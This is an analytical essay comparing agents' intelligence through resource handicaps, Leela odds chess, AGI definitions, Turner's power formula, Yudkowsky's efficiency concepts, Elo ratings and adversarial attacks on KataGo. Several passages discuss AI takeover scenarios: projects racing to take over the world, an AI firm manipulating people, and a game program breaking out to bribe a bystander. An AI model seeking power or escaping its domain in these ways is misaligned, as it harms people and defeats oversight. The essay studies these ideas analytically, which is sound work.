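The resource handicap is how many times more resources the weaker agent needs to do as well as the stronger one. To match A with *r* units, B needs *s* units, where 6 + log₂(*s*) = 10 + 0.5 × log₂(*r*). This gives *s* = 16√*r*, so the handicap is 16/√*r*. A does better when each agent has fewer than 256 units, and B does better when each has more. At 4,096 units each, B scores 18 bits and A scores 16, and A would need 65,536 units to match B.

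Since each agent leads over part of the range, neither is more intelligent by Yudkowsky's partial ordering. But we can still work out which will do better if we know how much each agent owns. If A has 16 units and B has 50, A does slightly better, because B would need 64 to match A. If B has 100, its extra resources more than make up for its weaker ideas.

A handicap of 16 for one pair of agents may be a poor guide to the handicap for another pair, or for the same pair when both have more resources. Some gaps are too large for any amount of resources to close. Yudkowsky illustrates this by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. If B's results levelled off at 9 bits, no amount of computer time would let it match A, and the handicap would be infinite. A reader of his essay wondered whether a human with ten times the memory would think better or just be overwhelmed,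 and suggested that the ability to use extra resources might be one dimension of intelligence.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess is one of the few fields where people have measured a handicap between humans and a far stronger machine. Several people outside the main project have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on ideas from Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, to play "at odds", starting without one of its pieces. These versions are so much stronger than humans that the result of an ordinary game shows little about the size of the gap. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run them, wrote in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that the version trained for knight odds would win every normal game against any human, with perhaps one draw in many thousands.

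The table gives the results of games played at odds. A win scores one point and a draw half a point. "3 min + 2 s" means a player has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. The ratings come from FIDE, the international chess federation, which calculates them from past results. A player normally must reach a rating of 2500 at some point to earn the highest title, grandmaster.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Opponent's time | Score, Leela first |
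|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Awonder Liang (2687) | 3 min + 2 s | 8–2 |
| a knight | Awonder Liang (2687) | slower games | 1.5–2.5 |
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura (world no. 2) | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem (average 2166) | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
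| its queen, while the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 at blitz) | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Liang's scores come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and his rating from the thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) also reported Nakamura's defeat at knight odds, and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gave the score at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference. Most of the other figures come from the team behind the odds versions, in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Xiong was the only player to win the $300 prize for a winning score over 30 games in a row, though several other grandmasters tried.

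Chess pieces are usually valued at 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. Without a rook, Leela has 34, so its opponents have about 15% more. An extra rook normally decides a game between strong players of equal skill, but Nakamura needed a larger advantage against Leela at blitz speed. The percentage is rough. Kaufman considers these piece values right for the endgame but wrong for the starting position, where he values a missing rook at about 4 pawns and a missing knight at about 3.

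The humans' other resource was time. Over a 60-move game, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move gives a player five minutes, while 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move gives two hours. At rook odds, Leela performed as an even match for a player rated 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters, but for one rated 2321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had the longer time. Leela still played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so only the humans had extra time. Having 24 times as long to think was worth nearly 600 rating points to them. That may be somewhat too high, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their skill. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela at rook odds in slow games, which would make the extra time worth about 500 points.

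Slower games help the human at knight odds, too. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4–3 with one game left in a match at the slow "classical" pace. The handicap Leela can overcome therefore depends on how long the human has to think, much as B's handicap in the example above depends on the amount of computer time.

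It also depends on skill at playing from behind. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, scored 7 points out of 21 at knight odds in three matches against grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that Leela's specialised version scored 15 out of 18 against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. The opponents differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but Kaufman says that in tests against programs trained on human games, the odds versions do far better from behind than any normal engine.

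Part of the skill is avoiding even exchanges. Kaufman explains that being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. Leela also keeps the position complicated until the human overlooks something. Kaufman checked the Jerusalem games with another engine, which rates how closely a player's moves match its own choices. Nobody had beaten Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players had lost with 90 to 92%. Against a perfect opponent, Leela would lose every game it began without a rook, so its greater skill can make up for the missing rook only because humans make mistakes.

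Chess also limits what the humans can do with an advantage. Outside chess, a richer competitor can usually buy advice or tools, but the humans can't trade an extra rook for advice or a chess engine of their own.

### How many people, and for how long

Leela's opponents in Jerusalem played separately. If all 17 had played together on one board and discussed each move, they might have done better, but the result would have compared Leela with a team. Anyone who claims that an AI system is more intelligent than "humans" has to specify how many humans and how much time they get.

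The AI researcher Richard Ngo used both numbers in a definition in his 2023 essay *Clarifying and Predicting AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can handle roughly the range of mental tasks that people can. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most human experts who are given time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short text. A one-month AGI would have to beat experts who had a month, which is enough time for much larger projects. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI outperforms groups of *n* experts who work together for time *t*.

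The *n* in the definition specifies how many people the system competes against. A system that beats any single lawyer who has a day to prepare is a (one day, 1)-AGI for legal work. Its record against single lawyers is weak evidence about whether it would beat a firm that puts 50 lawyers on a case for a month. The argument that a more intelligent AI system could take control requires an *n* that includes everyone who would resist and a *t* as long as the time they would have.

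The number of people and the time they work can't be multiplied into a single measure of ability. Twenty-four people working for an hour put in as many hours as one person working for a day, but the group can look into many possibilities at once, while the one person can build each step on the last. Definitions that specify both numbers therefore also give only a partial ordering. Ngo suggested that a superintelligence might be a system that outperforms eight billion people working together for a year, while Genewein and colleagues chose tens of thousands of experts and ten years. A system might meet either definition and fail the other.

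Ngo deliberately did not specify how much computing power the system may use. He expected that a system that could do a task at all could nearly always do it with a negligible share of the world's computers. If that is wrong for some task, a system could count as more intelligent than a team of experts and still be too expensive to use against them.

### The power of a position

The other half of the separation is to measure what an agent's position is worth without counting how well the agent thinks. Alexander Turner and his co-authors gave a formula for this in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The power of a state *s*, meaning the situation the agent is in, is

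POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R is a reward function, which gives a reward for each state and so stands for a goal. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward that any agent could expect to collect starting from *s*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

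Suppose a traveller is at a junction with roads to three towns, and she will stay for good in whichever town she picks. Each town's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on her goal. An optimal traveller picks the town with the highest of the three rewards, which averages 3/4, so the junction has a power of 3/4. If two of the roads are closed, she has to take the only town left, whose reward averages 1/2, so the power of her position falls to 1/2 even though she herself hasn't changed.

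The formula leaves out the traveller's intelligence because V\* assumes the best possible choices, so the power of the junction is 3/4 even for someone who can't read a map. One can measure how well a particular agent uses the position by replacing V\* with the total that agent would collect. A traveller who chooses a town at random averages 1/2, and one who always finds the best town averages 3/4. Similarly, Stalin's office would have the same power whoever held it, and one can judge his intelligence by comparing what he achieved with what other people could have achieved from the same office.

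This formula separates intelligence from resources imperfectly, because it assumes an optimal agent, which knows how its environment works. If a prisoner's cell has a combination lock, an optimal agent would enter the right code at once, so the formula gives the prisoner almost as much power as a free person, although he might not find the code in a lifetime. The formula therefore measures what a position makes possible, including possibilities that the agent in it would never discover. The result also depends on which goals the average includes and how much each counts. If most of the goals involve being left alone, for example, an agent may have more power in a hermit's hut than in a palace. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine in much the same way.

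### The two trading firms again

These measures differ on Alder, which has $10 million and better analysts, and Birch, which has $1 billion. Alder's expected profit per trade is 0.1% of its capital and Birch's is 0.04%, so Birch needs 2.5 times Alder's capital to make the same profit. This handicap is the same at every level of capital, so Alder ranks above Birch at forecasting share prices even by the partial ordering.

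However, Birch has 100 times Alder's capital, so its expected profit is 100/2.5 = 40 times Alder's.

Alder might not keep its lead if it had to manage a billion dollars, because its method could depend on trades too small to move the price. If Alder's accuracy fell to 51% at that size, it would expect to make $200,000 a trade, half of what Birch makes. Alder would then do better than Birch with little capital but worse with a lot, so neither firm would be more intelligent by the partial ordering.

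On Turner's measure, Birch has the stronger position, whoever its analysts are, because it can pay for anything Alder can and much more. Its position isn't 100 times as powerful, though, because the extra money makes no difference for the many goals that cost less than $10 million.

The analysts are harder to classify as either intelligence or resources. For tomorrow's trade, their skill is part of Alder's intelligence, but over a year Birch can hire them, so their skill is also something that money can buy. An AI system's computing power has the same double role. The hardware is a fixed part of the player during a single game of chess, but a system that earns money can rent more of it and may then think better. A comparison of two competitors therefore has to specify the period it covers, because competitors can buy more of what counts as intelligence over a longer period.

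## When one agent cannot find the other's mistakes

One can also compare two competitors by asking whether either can find the other's mistakes. This doesn't require listing environments or what each side owns. Yudkowsky built a definition on this idea. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain such as chess, if it never makes an error that you could systematically predict. This sense of "efficient" differs from the one in his definition of intelligence, where it meant sparing with resources.

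### Mistakes in belief and in choice

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if you had good reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, it could presumably work out the same thing and lower the estimate. As a formula,

E(truth − estimate | what you know) = 0

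where E is the expected value, and what you know includes the agent's estimate.

Epistemic efficiency is different from accuracy. Suppose one surveyor values every house $5,000 too high. Another is always off by $100,000, too high half the time and too low the other half, with no pattern that you can see. The first surveyor is far more accurate, but isn't epistemically efficient relative to you, because you can improve their valuations by subtracting $5,000. The second surveyor is efficient relative to you, because you can't improve their valuations unless you also have the first surveyor's.

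An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better:

EU(agent's strategy) ≥ EU(*s*) for every strategy *s* that you can think of

Here U is the agent's own utility, and *s* must be a strategy that the agent could actually use.

This gives a quick way to reject some predictions about AI systems. Yudkowsky's usual example is an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will buy steel at $900 a ton, and you know of a seller who charges $700. If the system is efficient relative to you, it won't pay $900 unless you missed a flaw in the cheaper steel or an advantage of the more expensive steel. You can't conclude that it will pay $700, because it may have found an even better option.

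Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends picturing the system as a time machine that checks how many paperclips would follow from each possible action and outputs the action that leads to the most. People who picture a mind instead may imagine persuading it to trade with humans rather than use them as raw material. The metaphor exaggerates the system's abilities, since a time machine could look up any encryption key.

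### Share prices and chess engines

Yudkowsky's main example of epistemic efficiency is the price of heavily traded shares over short periods. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, these prices already reflect what traders know. If traders could foresee a 10% rise next month, they would buy now, and the price would rise at once. Prices can still be wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody can reliably predict such changes a month ahead. When someone earns steady money from a simple method such as selling options, Yudkowsky suspects that a rare large loss will eventually wipe out the gains.

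A market can be efficient relative to one person and not another. Alder's analysts can predict a small part of the market's errors, while most people would do no better than chance.

A market only sets prices, so it has no counterpart to instrumental efficiency. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get a nuclear plant design at least as good as any a person could suggest.

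A fairly strong amateur might have beaten a chess engine of 1985 and noticed a habit, such as moving the queen more often than it needed to. The same amateur can't find any such habit in an engine of 2015 without a computer's help. If the engine makes a move that looks bad to him, he should conclude that it is better than it looks or that the move he preferred is worse than he thought. A grandmaster with hours to study the position has a better chance of finding a real mistake. When Yudkowsky wrote, he thought that a human might still sometimes find a better move than the strongest programs.

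### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

Efficiency is easy to confuse with two related ideas. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if you can't hold all its possible strategies in your mind, so it may do things you never considered. Vingean uncertainty, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is uncertainty about what an agent smarter than you will do. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves.

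You can still predict that Deep Blue will beat you. Efficiency allows such predictions because it sets a minimum for how well the agent will do. If you can see a forced win for an engine that is efficient relative to you, you know it will win, though perhaps with different moves.

An agent can be uncontainable without being efficient. A program that is less competent overall than its designers may still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

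In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent also uses facts you don't know. Someone in the 11th century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because he didn't know the physics that makes it work. An agent can be efficient relative to you without knowing such facts. It only has to consider every option you can think of and choose the best one, even if it never has an idea of its own.

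### Noughts and crosses, and the world beyond the board

Anyone who learns a few rules can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and two perfect players always draw. Each is efficient relative to the other, so efficiency alone doesn't make an agent more intelligent than its competitor. To call A more intelligent than B on the grounds that A is efficient relative to B, one would also have to require that B is not efficient relative to A.

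A program that never loses at noughts and crosses can still fail the test against a beginner. If it picks at random among moves that guarantee a draw, it may pass over one that sets a trap the beginner would probably fall into, and a spectator may notice the missed chance.

The result also depends on the limits of the domain. A novice can't predict a strong chess engine's moves, but he knows it won't knock the board over. The engine can't act off the board, so he can switch it off whenever he likes. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program without this limit, which turns its circuits into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Its domain is the real world, where no human can play perfectly. Yudkowsky calls an agent simply "efficient" if it is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and says such an agent is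 almost surely superintelligent.

### Corporations

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* disputes the claim that corporations are already superintelligences and are the real threat. It accepts that they far outperform individuals at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Kasparov once beat "the World", a large group of people who voted on each move, at chess. A company also doesn't think any faster than its employees.

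Yudkowsky argues that corporations aren't efficient relative to humans. A company's share price often jumps when the company reverses a decision that many investors had considered a mistake for years, such as its choice of chief executive. Investors who expect a share to rise can profit by buying it, and their purchases correct the price. But investors who think a company has the wrong chief executive can't replace him unless they buy enough of the company, so the mistake can last.

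Companies could improve their forecasts by running internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. According to Arbital, hardly any do, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

None of this evidence includes figures, and a jump in the share price shows what investors thought of the news, not that they could have identified the bad bosses in advance. Even so, corporations would surely fail the test, because they pass only if no human can predict any of their mistakes.

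A company can fail the test and still be hard to beat. A shopkeeper may see that the supermarket next door always orders too much bread, but the supermarket may still drive him out of business.

### Whether a superintelligence must be efficient at everything

In a comment on the Arbital article, a reader argued that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The argument makes two assumptions:

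1. An AI system won't knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its predictions.

Under assumptions 1 and 2, humans cannot predict a superintelligence's errors. The superintelligence can predict any error that humans can (assumption 2), so it would already have corrected it (assumption 1).

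However, a system can be better than humans at predicting errors and still miss some that a human could predict. Suppose a system's forecasts contain 100 errors, and the system can find 95 of them while a human expert can find 20. The expert's 20 may include one of the five that the system missed, just as proofreaders catch misprints in the work of much better writers. The argument works only if the system can find every error that any human could find, and assuming that comes close to assuming the conclusion.

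Leike and Hutter's version of AIXI, which uses a contrived universal Turing machine, is an extreme case of predictable error. A better-informed observer could predict every time that it would wrongly do nothing.

Assumption 1 is plausible for estimates, because correcting them takes almost no effort. Someone who knows that his kitchen scales read 10 grams too high can subtract 10 grams. Other errors are more expensive to remove. If a shop loses $50 a year because its till rounds prices badly, and a new till costs $2,000, keeping the old one may be the best strategy anyone can suggest, even though its errors are predictable.

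Paul Christiano (2015), an AI alignment researcher, gave a toy model that helps show how much a small weakness lowers the chance of winning a competition. He was discussing AI systems that achieve slightly less than their rivals with the same resources, but the arithmetic also applies to an error that lowers productivity. In the model, two projects race to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. Luck typically doubles or halves a project's productivity. A project that is 5% less productive before luck is counted still has about a 48% chance of winning. If removing the weakness would lower its productivity by 10%, its chance would fall to about 46%, so it should keep the weakness.

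Christiano added that the disadvantage matters more over time if the luck averages out. If the race had 100 stages, each with its own luck, and the project with the better average won, a 5% disadvantage in every stage would cut the chance of winning to about 30%. Removing the weakness would then be well worth a 10% loss in a single stage.

An error can do far more harm if a competitor knows about it. A tennis player with a slightly weak backhand loses few points to opponents who don't know about it, but many to one who aims every ball there. Superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them, so an agent can have serious weaknesses that its usual rivals never find.

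### Smarter in every way, or only in some

Another commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, because it roughly means being "smarter in every way", while people usually worry about systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter thought that when a system overtakes humans at the last few tasks, it becomes harder for humans to do anything useful, but neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind. The commenter even thought that assuming a system was smarter in every way made the safety problem easier, presumably because its designers could then count on it to notice whatever a sensible person would.

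The objector was probably Christiano. He and Yudkowsky were debating the efficiency of AI systems on the same site in December 2015, and one of Christiano's scenarios has the same emphasis. In the scenario, which Hanson quotes in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* on Overcoming Bias, an AI-run organisation that maximises profit outcompetes human organisations "at a wide range of tasks", including making cheaper goods, influencing government policy and manipulating people. Such an organisation could still make mistakes elsewhere that any human could point out.

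According to a comment on another Arbital article, Yudkowsky often says safety problems are hard because a system is not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible to expect from a system with enough cognitive power. He uses the concept to answer people who predict that a highly capable system will overlook something obvious, and to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things like corporations. He conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do, but maintained that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, since it can't even play superhuman chess.

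This last claim conflicts with his own article, which says that chess programs far stronger than any human were still not efficient relative to humans in general. A program can beat everyone and still occasionally make a mistake that a good spectator would notice.

The objector seems right about who would win a struggle for resources, because a competitor with visible faults can still win if it is good enough at the things that decide the struggle. Arbital itself says that efficiency relative to human civilisation is sufficient but not necessary for anticipating any tactic a human has thought of.

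### What a score leaves out

Suppose a system does better than a human expert on 95 tasks out of 100. The system is ahead overall, but we can't tell from the score whether the expert can predict what it will get wrong on the other five. If he can, he may be able to steer the contest towards those tasks. If the system is efficient relative to him on all 100, he can't count on it making any particular mistake, whichever tasks matter most.

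Efficiency leaves many pairs of agents unranked, though, because two specialists can usually find mistakes in each other's weaker fields. It also doesn't measure the size of a lead. An agent that is efficient relative to you may be vastly better than you or, as in noughts and crosses, only equally good.

A claim of efficiency is also hard to verify. A single error that people can reliably predict refutes it, but if nobody finds one, perhaps nobody has looked hard enough. Anyone who already believes that a system is efficient can explain away an apparent mistake as a clever move. In chess the result soon shows who was right, but a business strategy may run for years before anyone can tell.

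The idea helps a defender rule out plans that rely on such an agent overlooking something. Leaving a bank's skylight unlocked because burglars seldom look up won't work against a burglar who is efficient relative to the bank's security staff, since he will think of anything they can think of. A steel shutter might still keep him out, because it can stop him even if he notices the skylight.

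## Comparing agents by direct contests

Perhaps the more intelligent of two competitors is the one that wins when they meet. Anyone can check who won a match, whereas it can take years to find out whether an agent makes no foreseeable mistakes. But a match only ranks the agents against each other and gives neither a score of its own. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that a two-player game yields a relative measure of intelligence, while a one-player game can yield an absolute one.

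### Elo ratings

A single match can turn on luck, so chess organisations combine many results into a rating. The usual method comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so A should score about 91 points in 100 games. Both ratings change after each game. If a player can gain or lose at most 20 points at a time, A gains about 2 points for beating B, because a win was likely anyway, and loses about 18 for losing.

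Ratings also predict games between players who have never met. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, then A should score 0.99 against C. A might score only 0.93, which would mean that the ratings have the order right but that the 800-point gap between A and C is too large. C might also outscore A, in which case the order would be wrong too.

A single rating can fail badly at predicting who wins, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors. Each beats one of the others and loses to the other. If they all play each other equally often, they end up with about the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match every time, even though every match has a certain winner. Like simple majority votes among environments, such contests are non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can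 beat C without A beating C.

Researchers often rank language models with Elo ratings based on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), these comparisons are often not transitive, and some recent studies use plain win rates instead.

### Splitting a game into a ranking and a cycle

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved that any two-player zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the result is the difference between the ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses cancel out over all its opponents.

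Here is how the split works for three football teams:

| Match | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins by 4 | A by 1 | A by 3 |
| B against C | B wins by 4 | B by 1 | B by 3 |
| C against A | C wins by 1 | A by 2 | C by 3 |

Suppose team A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. A team's rating is its average margin, counting an imaginary draw against itself, so A's rating is (4 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. A has the highest rating even though it loses to C, which has the lowest. Subtracting the difference in ratings from each margin leaves a cycle in which each team wins once by 3 and loses once by 3.

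An observer can easily miss a cycle. Someone who has seen only rock play paper would conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues note that it is always possible that an agent that seems inferior to another is part of a cycle nobody has fully observed. They also point out that a non-transitive game may have no best agent.

Contests over how to divide resources are especially prone to cycles. Say two companies each have $6 million to spend on advertising in three cities. The bigger spender wins each city, and the company that wins more cities wins overall. A split of 4-2-0 loses to 0-4-2, which loses to 2-0-4, which loses to 4-2-0. Game theorists call this kind of game Colonel Blotto, and Balduzzi and colleagues describe it as highly non-transitive. A company that learns its rival's split in advance can win without being better at anything else.

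### Where cycles are most common

Most games lie somewhere between these extremes. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes a spectrum from games with no cycles to games in which all the players belong to the same cycle. A game's place on this spectrum may also depend on how good the players are.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of cycles at that level, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The top is widest in the middle because middling players have many styles that beat one another. It narrows towards the upper end because very strong players win whatever their opponent's style, and towards the lower end because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

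Some games provably contain enormous cycles of strategies. Two players can use their early moves to send each other messages, as long as those moves don't yet decide the game. Each player announces a number, both look up the pair of numbers in a table, and the player listed as the loser deliberately loses. If each player can send *n* bits before the outcome is settled, such a table can produce any pattern of wins and losses among 2^*n* strategies. Noughts and crosses leaves room for about 5.6 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

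Hardly anyone would play like that, and the proof doesn't show that cycles become rarer among the strongest players. Czarnecki and colleagues base that claim on tests of nine games, in which they found the predicted shape. If they are right, a single rating becomes more reliable as players get stronger, which would support the claim that a far more intelligent agent beats its competitors whatever their strengths.

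### Play that can't be beaten and play that wins the most

A player's exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it, for a strategy *s* in a two-player zero-sum game, as

exploitability(*s*) = max over *t* of u(*t*, *s*) − v

where u(*t*, *s*) is what an opponent using strategy *t* can expect to win against *s*, and v is what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero. A player who chooses each option a third of the time, at random, has zero exploitability, because no opponent can do better than break even.

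But a strategy with zero exploitability can miss out on winnings. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner $1, and an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Strategy | Expected winnings per round against this opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | $0.17 | $0.33 |
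| Always paper | $0.25 | $1 |

Always choosing paper wins the most, but only while the opponent's habit lasts. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. A "restricted Nash response" is a compromise in which the player assumes that the opponent will keep to the habit with probability *p* and otherwise choose the most damaging reply. In this example, the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time if *p* is below 2/3, to use the mixture of paper and rock if *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, and to always play paper if *p* is above 8/9.

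Which agent comes out ahead therefore depends on which contests count. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, but against a group of people who favour rock, a player who always chooses paper wins the most money. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) scores poker agents by their winnings against a given opponent, as a share of the most that any strategy could win from that opponent. By that standard, playing equal thirds against people who favour rock scores zero. Likewise, a company may never lose to its main rival and still fall behind because the rival makes more money from everyone else.

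Testing agents only against a fixed set of opponents can miss serious weaknesses that other opponents could exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates the best reply to an agent exactly, but this is feasible only in fairly small games. In larger ones, researchers train a second agent to exploit the first. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for liar's poker, a bluffing game. Exploiters won about 1 unit a round from early versions of an agent called Solly, but only about 0.25 from versions with more training. A better exploiter might win more by finding weaknesses that these missed.

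### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

A striking test of this kind was in Go, where players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker by having it repeatedly play frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. Before each move, the attacker searched through possible continuations and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the network's internal numbers.

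The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead, though training it took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Banning early passes stopped the attack.

Another attacker, trained against KataGo with the ban in place, found a deeper weakness. It builds a small group that looks lost and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person who had played for a few months might have found the move that saves the ring.

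Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo looked at about 4,000 positions before each move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo looked at 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but in five positions from games it had lost, it still chose a losing move after looking at a billion positions.

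The attacker was very weak against ordinary players. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the attacker.

People can also learn the trick. Another member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, without a computer's help. Humans needed Leela to start a piece down to have a chance, but he beat the Go program even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

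The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes its title from these results. The title is right if "superhuman" means that no human can win, but KataGo would still beat any professional who didn't know the trick. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which gets better results than humans do, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every possible position. By these definitions, KataGo's play is superhuman but not perfect.

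KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker then lost almost every game, but after more training it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo, which looked at about 4,000 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

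| Defence | Attacker | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
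| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid it. The other attacks all use rings. In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer commented that the particular variant one attacker happens to find probably shouldn't be given much weight. KataGo may therefore have one persistent weakness and a few lesser ones, rather than a great many.

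Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round training, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. But a new attacker could then study the finished defender and exploit it with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that defender. In all these experiments, the side that adapted last had the advantage. A competitor that learned from each defeat would be harder to exploit than one that has stopped learning.

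Wang and colleagues take their results as evidence against the claim that play between very strong Go players is nearly free of cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues could reply that the narrow tip of the spinning top represents perfect play, and that KataGo may still be far below it. That would defend their theory but make it less useful for predicting contests, because an agent could be far better than every human and still not be near the tip.

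### How much thinking it takes to out-think an opponent

An attacker that can predict its opponent's moves has a great advantage, so it matters how much more computing power than the opponent has is needed for prediction. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard studied this with a game between a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1, knowing each other's past choices. The predictor wins if the choices match, and otherwise the evader wins.

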